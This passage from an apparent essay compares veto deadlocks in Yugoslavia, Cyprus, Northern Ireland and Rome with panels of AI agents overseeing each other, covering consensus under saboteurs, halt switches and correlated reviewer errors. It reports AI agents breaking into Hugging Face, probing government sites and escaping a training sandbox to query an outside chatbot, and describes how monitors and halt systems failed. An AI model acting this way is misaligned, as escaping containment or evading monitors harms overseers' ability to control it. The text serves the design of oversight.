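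Even so, the rule mostly exposed a conflict that already existed. The presidency had governed under it for a decade, when its members disagreed less. Mesić took the chair about six weeks late. By then Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence and fighting had begun, and ending the deadlock did not restore the government's authority.

### Cyprus, 1960 to 1963

Cyprus's 1960 constitution gave it a Greek Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios, and a Turkish Cypriot vice-president, Fazıl Küçük. Turkish Cypriots were about a fifth of the population. Aydoğdu's *Kolejyal Yürütme Uygulamaları* classes this as a collegial executive because the two leaders had nearly equal powers. Either had 15 days to veto laws and decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security, or to send them back for reconsideration.

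The legislature, with 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members, had a similar safeguard. Country Studies' *1960 Constitution* explains that laws on taxes, elections and municipalities needed a separate majority of each community's members. Eight Turkish Cypriots could defeat a tax law that the other 42 members supported.

Küçük used his veto only once, according to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*. Makarios wanted a fully integrated army, but Küçük would accept mixed battalions only if the companies within them were separate. On 20 October 1961, Küçük vetoed the integrated version. Makarios then said that the country could not afford an army anyway. Planning stopped, and paramilitary forces grew up in both communities instead. This fits Tsebelis's model well, since each leader apparently preferred no army to the other's army, which left the winset empty.

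By December 1961, Turkish Cypriot members were refusing to support tax laws in protest at the government's failure to carry out other parts of the constitution, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution*. The ministry is not a neutral source, but if its account is right, these members did not object to the taxes themselves and were using their power over taxes to get their way on other subjects, such as the share of civil service jobs reserved for Turkish Cypriots.

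Turkish Cypriots blamed the paralysis on the government's refusal to honour the constitution, while Makarios blamed the constitution itself. In 1963 he proposed to abolish both vetoes and the separate majorities, as UNFICYP, the United Nations force in Cyprus, recounts. Fighting between the communities broke out that December.

The drafters of Cyprus's constitution were trying to contain an existing dispute over whether the country held one political community or two. Creating an integrated army by majority vote would not have made Turkish Cypriots trust it. Even so, the rules deserve more of the blame here than in Yugoslavia. They let a minority block decisions on several subjects, so a quarrel about jobs or municipalities could hold up tax collection.

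### Agreement when some members are faulty

In both countries the members at least knew how everyone had voted. Computers in a network may not know this, because a faulty one can send different votes to different computers. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) restates the classical result on this problem, from the early 1980s. If up to f members may behave in any way, a procedure can guarantee agreement among the rest only if the group has at least 3f + 1 members. Tolerating one faulty member therefore takes at least four members in total, and tolerating two takes at least seven.

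To see why three are too few, suppose A, B and C must all approve an action or all refuse it. A is faulty, and tells B "approve" and C "refuse". B truthfully tells C that A said "approve". C would have received the same messages if A had told both "refuse" and B had lied, so C cannot tell which of them to ignore. A fourth member supplies another report, and the members can follow the majority. If members sign their messages, B can prove what A said, and a smaller group is enough.

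The bound matters when agents have to agree without a trusted program to collect and count their votes, for instance because they have different owners who trust no common operator. It does not apply to the bank's reviewers if they have such a program.

Meeting the bound only means that a suitable procedure exists, and agents left to themselves may not follow one. Anand and Pappas asked 15 honest agents, running the small model Llama 3.2 3B, to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 while saboteurs tried to prevent agreement. By the classical result, a group with 15 honest members can tolerate seven saboteurs. In one set of ten trials per condition, the honest agents agreed seven times with no saboteurs, once with two and three times with four. When the researchers added a filter that removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, the agents agreed in all ten trials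 with two saboteurs and in all ten with four. The saboteurs had been proposing extreme numbers, which the filter could remove. Moderate proposals might have got past it.

### Do AI agents reach agreement?

Agents may fail to agree even when nobody is trying to stop them. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents had to settle on one of the numbers their members had first proposed. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. Only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. The success rate collapsed when a single saboteur was added to eight honest agents. With or without saboteurs, the groups that failed mostly ran out of rounds without agreeing, and groups rarely settled on an invalid number.

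The models in that experiment were small, and size made a large difference. Qwen3 agents with 14 billion parameters agreed in 67.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for those with 8 billion. Stronger models do much better on an easier task. In *AgentsNet*, Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) had 4 to 16 agents choose between 0 and 1 while talking only to their neighbours in a network. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed every time, while the two weakest models agreed just under 70% of the time.

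Agents may also fail to agree when the group is too large. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that in groups of 50, some models always reached full agreement and others never did, and proposed that each model has a critical group size above which agreement stops emerging. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) puts that size at about 50 for Llama-3-70B and at least 1,000 for more capable models. A panel of reviewers would be far smaller than either.

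Agreement is harder when the agents want different things. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and told them to agree on red or blue. Half would earn 20 pence for red and 15 for blue, and the other half the reverse. If they did not all agree within 50 rounds, nobody earned anything. Six open models reached agreement in 165 of 2,160 games, or 7.6%, and ChatGPT 5.6-sol in 129 of 180, or 72%. The difference is larger in the six versions of the game that all the models played, where the open models agreed in 2 of 1,080 games. Most of their successes came in a version that ChatGPT never played, in which agents could message the whole network. People in comparable experiments succeeded between 18% and 95% of the time.

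Most of the failures were again stalls, and even ChatGPT had them. When the network consisted of nine tight clusters of four agents and the agents could not send messages, it failed in all 30 games. An agent that follows the majority of its neighbours will settle on its own cluster's colour and keep it, even if the next cluster has settled on the other colour. When neighbours could exchange messages, ChatGPT succeeded in 18 of 30 games.

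No colour or number was correct in these games, so agents could fail to agree but could hardly agree on a wrong answer. When a question has a right answer, agents often agree too soon. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) followed 1,963 questions on which agents disagreed at first. After three rounds of debate, they had agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to 469 of them, or 23.9%. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted records of failed group work and found 2,677 with errors in how the group reached its decision. In 1,913 of these, the agents had converged too early, often because each took the others' agreement as evidence. For a safety check, agreeing on a wrong answer is usually worse than deadlock, because a mistaken panel lets the action through, while a deadlocked one normally leaves things as they are.

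### Which human causes of deadlock do agents share?

Yugoslav and Cypriot leaders represented rival constituencies that might have punished them for giving way. An AI agent has a constituency only if someone gives it one. A company that runs both of its reviewers has no reason to give them rival constituencies, but agents acting for different owners would have them from the start.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, describes such a deadlock among three agents. Each represented a group and tried to get it the best payoff. One agent chose which plan to put to a vote, and unless all three approved it, every group received a fallback payment. In one game the fallback was 41, 42 and 42 points. The second agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, which would have made every group better off. The first agent proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, the second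 voted it down, and all three groups got the fallback.

Two of the four plans in every game were better than the fallback for everybody, so the winset was never empty. Yet only 6 of 60 games ended in such a plan. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, and the second agent voted against every offer that would have lost its group points. So the deadlock came from the agent that controlled the ballot, at a step that the veto-player model takes for granted. When Ali showed that agent how many groups would gain from each plan, the number of successful games rose to 31.

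Majority rule avoids such deadlocks. In an earlier set of Ali's games, played by GPT-4.1, it passed 15 of 24 offers, but all 15 left one group worse off. Unanimity passed only two offers, and both helped everyone.

Agents may also form factions even when they have nothing to gain. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), 9 to 25 agents from several model families had to make a joint decision, such as electing a leader. When the agents could see each other's model family, they sided with their own, and the success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The same split appeared when the labels were false or were names of colours, and disappeared without labels. An operator can hide such labels, an option Yugoslavia did not have with the leaders who represented its republics.

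The Cypriot tactic of blocking one thing to win another depends on linking separate decisions. A reviewer that judges each request separately, with no memory of the others, cannot link them.

AI agents have only a partial counterpart to pride, in the sense of unwillingness to back down in public. Some are stubborn. In one version of Jones and colleagues' game, no agent running Qwen 2.5 72B abandoned its preferred colour in any of 30 games. Agents may be stubborn partly because they can see what they said before. *Silent Dissent* (2026) tested whether an agent would go along when scripted colleagues unanimously gave a wrong answer. One small Qwen model gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it could not. Measurements of the models' internal activity showed that, after giving in, agents often still represented a fact that had led to their original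 answer. Hiding earlier answers might therefore break some deadlocks, but the resulting agreement would be less useful as a check.

A few words in the instructions can make agents distrust each other. When Berdoz and colleagues warned the larger Qwen3 model that some of the other agents might be malicious, agreement fell from 75.4% to 59.1%, although every agent in those runs was honest. In Cyprus distrust had built up over years, while here it came from a warning that an operator can delete. But an overseer's job is to suspect the agent it oversees, so an operator who deletes the warning to avoid stalls may also get a reviewer that approves too readily.

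## Default outcomes and emergency powers

In January 2019, political deadlock had left both the United States and Spain without an agreed national budget. Parts of the US government closed for 35 days, and about 800,000 federal employees missed their pay. Spanish ministries carried on much as before, because Spain's constitution extends the previous year's budget until parliament passes a new one.

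A default outcome is what happens when nobody reaches a decision. Most defaults take one of these forms:

- The action stops or never begins. Most US agencies may not spend money that Congress hasn't approved.
- Whatever is already happening continues, as in Spain.
- Someone else decides. If the bank's case handler and payment reviewer can't agree on an amount, the question might go to a manager.

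The default also affects how often people deadlock, because they compare each proposal with what they will get if they refuse it. In the earlier example, three managers who wanted spending limits of $70, $60 and $40 could not agree to change the existing $50. If the limit instead falls to $0 at the end of the year unless they agree on a new one, the manager who wants $40 will accept anything below $80, since that is closer to $40 than zero is. The other two will accept limits above $80 as well, so any figure between $0 and $80 will pass. A worse default makes agreement easier, but it does more harm if they fail to agree, and it doesn't guarantee that they will. American politicians know the harm a government shutdown does and still let shutdowns happen.

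### Stopping before the start and stopping midway

Blocking an action before it starts is usually safe. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at its tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay may have cost OpenAI some sales, but customers could keep using the models they already had.

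Stopping an agent partway through an action can do harm. Suppose an agent is replacing the password that a hospital's computers use to open patient records. It cancels the old password, but a monitor halts it before it has given the new one to every computer. Doctors at the remaining computers can't open records. Letting the agent finish would have been safer, unless it was doing or planning something worse.

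Designers can often avoid this by changing the order of the steps. If the agent distributes the new password first and cancels the old one last, every computer has a working password whenever the halt comes. Database software can also undo an unfinished transaction, so that money doesn't leave one account without reaching another. But some steps, such as emailing a customer, can't be undone.

A halt is also risky when the agent is protecting something. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. A switch that stopped every model at once would stop the defenders too, so an attacker might want to trigger it.

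### Northern Ireland's joint office

When Northern Ireland's leaders have deadlocked, other people have made the decisions. Since the 1998 settlement that largely ended thirty years of violence, a First Minister and a deputy First Minister have shared the highest office. Despite their titles, they have equal powers and must act jointly. In practice, one is a unionist, who wants Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and the other is a nationalist, who wants a united Ireland. If either leaves office, the other loses it too, and the posts stay empty until both sides nominate someone, so one large party can bring down the executive but cannot restore it alone.

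In January 2017 Martin McGuinness of the nationalist party Sinn Féin resigned as deputy First Minister in a dispute over a costly heating subsidy. His resignation also removed the First Minister, Arlene Foster of the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). The other ministers left office at an election that March, and the parties took until January 2020 to form a new executive.

Civil servants ran the departments in the meantime, but their powers were unclear at first. In 2018 the courts ruled that officials could not approve a large waste incinerator without a minister. The UK Parliament then let senior officials take departmental decisions they judged to be in the public interest, although the government told them in guidance to leave major new policies to ministers. Parliament also passed Northern Ireland's budgets. The UK government had ruled the region directly during earlier breakdowns but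 declined to do so this time. Schools and hospitals stayed open, but hardly anyone had the authority to reform them.

A party that prefers the default to any deal it is likely to get can wait. In July 2019 Parliament changed the default in Northern Ireland by voting to decriminalise abortion and introduce same-sex marriage there unless the executive returned by 21 October. The DUP opposed both changes, but Sinn Féin supported them and so had no reason to hurry back into the executive. On the last day unionist members recalled the Assembly, but it could not elect a Speaker without nationalist support, and both reforms went ahead.

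The executive fell again in February 2022, when the DUP's Paul Givan resigned as First Minister in protest at post-Brexit trade rules. This time the other ministers stayed on as caretakers until October, but they could not agree a budget because the executive could not meet without its two leaders. Officials then took over again, under a law much like the 2018 one. The UK's Secretary of State for Northern Ireland set the budget and cut Assembly members' pay by 27.5%. By January 2024 more than 100,000 public employees were on strike over pay. The executive returned on 3 February.

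Officials kept essential services going both times, but they could do little beyond maintaining what existed, and the harm slowly built up. A company whose agents deadlock could appoint a similar caretaker, which might be allowed to pay the electricity bill but not to sign new contracts. The company would also need a way to end the caretaker's term. Northern Ireland had deadlines for forming an executive, but they put little pressure on the parties because the British government kept extending them.

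### The Roman dictatorship

Rome dealt with some emergencies by putting one man above both consuls. One consul named a dictator, usually at the Senate's request, and did not need his colleague's consent. The consuls stayed in office but had to obey him. The dictator had a particular task, such as fighting a war or holding an election. His power lasted six months at most, and Romans expected him to resign sooner if he finished his task sooner. According to Livy, Cincinnatus rescued a trapped army in 458 BC and resigned about two weeks after his appointment.

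Appointing a dictator could itself cause a dispute. Livy writes that in 431 BC the consuls agreed only that they did not want a dictator. At the Senate's request, the tribunes, who represented the common people, threatened to imprison them, and the consuls drew lots to decide which of them would name one. Letting one man choose was also risky. In 249 BC the consul Claudius Pulcher, who had just lost a fleet, named one of his own attendants dictator, and the Senate forced the man to resign.

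Historians disagree about whether Rome created the dictatorship to remedy divided command. Livy links the appointment of the first dictator, traditionally dated to 501 BC, to fear of a war, and notes that people could not turn from him to a colleague of equal power, as they could with a consul. The Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus thought the Senate mainly wanted to make poor citizens serve in the army, since they could not appeal against a dictator's punishments. If Drogula is right that early Rome did not have two equal consuls, the office can hardly have been created to resolve disputes between them. Its later uses only partly support the idea that it was a remedy for divided command. Many dictators held elections or performed religious rites because the consuls were away, which seems to fit better with Lintott's view of the office as an insurance policy.

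A dictator also had a deputy, the master of the horse. Webb notes that a speech in Livy strongly implies the two were colleagues. In 217 BC, during the war with Hannibal, the people gave the deputy Minucius powers equal to those of the dictator Fabius, whose caution had made him unpopular. The two split the army. Minucius walked into a trap, and Fabius had to rescue him.

More than 70 dictators served between 501 and 202 BC, and none of them made himself a permanent ruler. The time limit helped because a dictator's term ended by default, without anyone having to agree to remove him. He would also have had trouble staying on by force, since his soldiers were citizens who expected to go home, and the Senate and consuls could still oppose him.

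Rome then appointed no dictators for 120 years. Sulla revived the title in 82 BC, after his army had won a civil war and both consuls had died. A law made him dictator with no time limit so that he could rewrite the constitution. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and eventually resigned. Julius Caesar held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, then for longer terms, and was made dictator for life in early 44 BC. A group of senators killed him within weeks, and Mark Antony had the office abolished.

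Sulla and Caesar took the old title of dictator without its limits, including the traditional six-month term, and they had armies loyal to them personally. Software can enforce such limits more reliably than Roman custom did. An operator could give an agent emergency access that expires after an hour, whether or not the agent has finished. This fails if the agent can renew its own access, so someone else has to control renewals. The limit would also have to be far shorter than Rome's, because an agent can do a great deal in six months.

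### One to stop, all to start

Many safety systems let any one party stop an action but require all parties to agree before it starts. In Chen and colleagues' terms, this rule replicates the authority to stop and separates the authority to start. Northern Ireland applies a similar rule to its executive as a whole.

Databases use the same rule when one transaction changes records on several computers. A coordinating program first checks whether each computer can make the change. It signals them to go ahead only if all of them can, and otherwise they all cancel.

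The rule lets one careful overseer prevent harm without persuading anyone else. A bad action gets through only if every overseer misses it. This is valuable when an action could do great damage and stopping it would do little harm.

But the rule also gives a lot of power to anyone who wants to obstruct. In the parliament of Poland-Lithuania, a single deputy could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, so a foreign power could block a reform by bribing one deputy. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, from 1733, only one session passed any laws. That parliament was much larger than any likely panel of reviewers, but a saboteur could stop the agents' work in the same way, by fooling only the most gullible reviewer.

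The damage from false alarms depends heavily on how long it takes to restart. Suppose each of n overseers halts a system by mistake λ times per day on average, and each restart takes T days. The system then runs for an average of 1/(nλ) days between false halts, so the share of time it spends running is

1 / (1 + nλT).

If five overseers each make one such mistake per 100 days of running, the system runs 91% of the time when a restart takes two days and 50% of the time when it takes 20 days.

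If restarting a system requires everyone's consent, the overseer who halted it can keep it halted forever, but if the party that wanted to act can restart it alone, a halt is little more than a warning. OpenAI chose something close to a warning for a model that works on long tasks. In July 2026 it had paused staff access to the model after seeing failures that its tests missed, and it restored limited access with a new monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can continue it if the alarm was false. A compromise would let one overseer stop a system for a day but require a second to extend the halt.

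Databases have a worse version of the restart problem. Once a computer has agreed to a change, it can't back out, because the other computers may already have made it. If the coordinator crashes before announcing the result, the computer has to keep the records locked and wait, because neither cancelling the change nor completing it is a safe default.

### OpenAI's halt system and training pauses

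In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then halted research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and reviewed each project before letting it resume. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

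In August OpenAI also described a new rule for the most serious alerts from its monitors. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in its isolation from the internet and used it to question an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. According to 罗 (2026), in the Chinese commentary *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, the team was confused about whether to pause. The written default was to stop, but in practice the run continued by default because the agent needed nobody's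 permission to carry on.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. One is a central halt system called Control Room, which OpenAI describes further in *Control Room*. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A monitor or a person flags the job, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request for output. The delay arises because that software briefly stores earlier permissions, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request from research on the most advanced models. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

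A job that needs permission for each new output stops by default. If Control Room had worked this way in September, the agent would have lost access to the model within a minute of the decision to stop it. Detection, which took up to 15 minutes, would then have been the slower step. 罗 reports that monitors had also failed to flag earlier attempts to use the same gap, and a fast switch can't stop an action that nobody notices. Stopping a model's output also may not stop a program that the model has already launched.

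OpenAI kept training and evaluation of its most capable models paused until 1 October. It had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It planned to check its fixes and attack its own defences first, and to train a new model instead of continuing with the one that had escaped. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI went further and argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any such run.

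OpenAI's leaders seem to have the final say on whether to restart a stopped run. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends the safeguards for releasing a model, the leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The advisory group may also review decisions made during research, according to 日本時事新聞. So one monitor can stop a run, but restarting it doesn't clearly require the consent of everyone who might object. The leaders who decide are also the people harmed by delay.

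### Whether the power to halt concentrates control

A halt system can't move money or train a model, so controlling it is less dangerous than controlling the agents themselves. But a person who could choose which jobs to stop might stop a rival's research, or stop the monitors and leave the agents they watch running. That person could also demand concessions for not using the switch, as Turkish Cypriot legislators reportedly did with their power over taxes.

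Control Room also puts every stop order through one system. Many monitors and employees may be able to send an order, but an administrator might be able to ignore it or clear the flag. Refusing requests during a breakdown would not help, because the system would still be running and granting permission. In this case, duplicating authority would make the company safer, because a separate team could cut the network connection if a stop order failed.

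None of this restrains OpenAI's leaders if they want to continue. 罗 argues that warnings about AI risk need to be backed by rules that bind every company equally, and notes that the calls to slow down have come from the companies in the lead. Some outside powers to halt models are appearing. A regulator that can only stop a model gains less control than one that can also direct its use. Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to order a model off its market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*), but this power would not have stopped the September run, because that model was never on the market. In the United States, lawmakers have been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*).

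## Independence: when several agents make the same mistake

Letting any one overseer stop an action prevents harm only if at least one of them notices the danger. The earlier calculation for three reviewers put the chance that they all miss a harmful action at 0.1%, but it assumed that they make their mistakes independently. Two events are independent if learning that one has happened doesn't change the probability of the other:

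P(A | B) = P(A).

Suppose two reviewers each approve 10% of harmful payments by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 1%. If they always go wrong on the same payments, both approve 10%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. A correlation coefficient shows where a pair lies between these extremes. If each reviewer is wrong with probability p, and both are wrong together with probability q, the correlation is

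ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. If both reviewers approve 3.7% of harmful payments, it is 0.3.

Correlated error is the tendency of several agents to be wrong on the same cases without communicating. Unlike collusion, in which agents cooperate to defeat a check, it requires no intent. Two reviewers that have never exchanged a message will both pay a forged invoice if both have learned to trust its letterhead. Correlated error also differs from party loyalty, as on Uruguay's council, because members who vote with their party do so knowingly. Preventing agents from communicating makes collusion harder but doesn't remove the causes of correlated error.

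### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for consulting several judges is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes a group that chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. Condorcet made two assumptions about its members:

- Competence: every member has the same probability of being right, and it is above one half.
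- Independence: whether one member is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.

The majority's chance of being right therefore rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes), approaching 100%. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

Similar AI models violate the second assumption. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their votes still correlate if they have seen the same evidence or learned to interpret it the same way. Two agents that read the same invoice share evidence, and if they learned from the same web pages, they probably interpret it similarly too.

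If we consider one invoice at a time, so that the evidence is fixed, the reviewers' remaining errors may be close to independent, as the theorem requires. But the theorem also assumes competence, and that assumption fails on misleading invoices. On a clever forgery, each reviewer might have only a 40% chance of being right. A majority of three would then be right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2% of the time. Enlarging the panel therefore makes it more accurate on ordinary cases but less accurate on misleading ones, which attackers produce on purpose.

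### Three reviewers who sometimes share a judgement

Suppose the three reviewers share one judgement in 30% of cases and judge independently in the rest. Each still passes 10% of harmful actions and refuses 10% of good ones. When they share a judgement, they protect the company no better than one reviewer would. A rule of unanimity therefore passes

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0307

of harmful actions, or 3.07%, about 31 times the figure for independent reviewers.

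| Rule | Harmful actions passed: independent | Harmful actions passed: 30% shared | Good actions blocked: independent | Good actions blocked: 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 27.1% | 22.0% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| All three | 0.1% | 3.1% | 27.1% | 22.0% |

Adding reviewers of the same kind hardly helps. If ten of them all had to approve an action, they would still pass 3.0% of harmful actions, because no number of reviewers can catch the mistakes they all share. They would also block 49% of good actions, compared with 22% for three reviewers.

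In this example, the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is 0.3, the same as the share of cases they judge alike. But Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that in a group of three or more, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often everyone fails at once. Three reviewers with 10% error rates and pairwise correlations of 0.3 could jointly pass anywhere from 0% to 3.7% of harmful actions, depending on how their errors overlap.

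### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, some used N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the programs vote on each output. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Some Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Neither safeguard would detect a mistake that both programs made.

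In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a direct test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

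Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Using two universities made little difference, since the shared faults in a first analysis all appeared at both. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but considered only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) that would show it. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. The second explanation would be bad for AI oversight, because developers who test their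 models in similar ways would miss similar mistakes.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small program, and that voting might still be worthwhile. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study anyway, and the two answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It combined five coding tools with 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle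 that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Programs written with different companies' tools made this mistake, in all three languages.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average trio. But most of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each.

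### How often language models err together

The first large measurements for language models used multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models on one leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, when random choice among the wrong answers would give 13%. Among 71 models on another, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when different companies had built them.

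Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The difficulty of the questions doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. Strong models might make similar mistakes because they get only the hardest questions wrong, and those questions lead every model to the same errors, but mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions. When the researchers had models grade one another's answers, the graders favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for each model's accuracy. An agent reviewing other agents' work may therefore be most lenient with those that resemble it.

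Newer models have not escaped the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For five small open models the figure was 0.20. A standard formula converts n judges with average correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

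n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

By this measure, the three frontier judges provide as much statistical evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The number does not predict how accurate their majority vote will be.

Models also make correlated errors on tasks other than judging responses. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

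The study that most closely matches a panel of overseers is Li and Hai's *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). They collected 174,384 votes in which 28 models approved or rejected claims, solutions to mathematics problems and computer programs. Errors by open models from different families had correlations of about 0.6. These correlations are for an underlying continuous score, and they run higher than correlations between plain right-or-wrong results. Josef Chen's data on mathematics, for example, give 0.78 by the first method and 0.53 by the second. Even so, the effect on voting is large. Li and Hai calculate that if each agent is right 80% of the time, the correlations they typically found would leave a majority vote among infinitely many agents with 21% to 90% of a single agent's error rate.

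More capable models do not always make more correlated errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found that the errors of the two best, Claude and Gemini, were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90.

A panel can still fail completely when it includes nearly every well-known model. Josef Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these, since a wrong key marks correct answers as wrong. On multiple-choice science questions at graduate level, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen asked 79 of those questions again without the options, every model got the same 10 wrong. Options give each model a chance of guessing correctly. A reviewer that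 can only approve or reject can also guess correctly, but guessing is a poor safeguard because it also blocks good actions.

### Making reviewers more independent

Asking one model several times is the easiest way to fill a panel, but it adds almost no independent judgment. When Li and Hai sampled the same model repeatedly, the median correlation between samples was 1.00. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the style of the instructions made no measurable difference on their main set of questions.

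Using different models is better than asking one model repeatedly. Josef Chen compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from several models of about the same quality. The mixed group's errors were less correlated (0.42 against 0.80), and when each group gave three answers, the mixed group was right about 2.7 percentage points more often.

It is less clear whether the models also need to come from different developers. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. In Josef Chen's tests, correlations on mixed questions were 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On harder questions, they were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found no advantage, with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between frontier models from different providers.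 Using a second developer may still be worthwhile as protection against an attacker who has broken into the first, but it removes few ordinary mistakes.

Models from different companies may still be similar. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between the models.

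For similar reasons, giving each family of models a single vote may not help much. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, proposes this to keep one large family from outvoting the rest. The argument depends on errors being more correlated within families than between them, and among Hossain's frontier judges they weren't.

Training models on different data should help, since their shared sources are a likely cause of shared mistakes. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit in which Kuai and colleagues traced similarities between model families to common training texts, similar methods of shaping behaviour, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Small changes late in training do not remove these similarities. When Hossain and colleagues gave three open models some extra training, the correlation fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two judges that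 differed only in the random starting point of their training had more correlated errors than judges built on different models. A fairer test would compare strong models trained from the start on separate data, but this would be very expensive.

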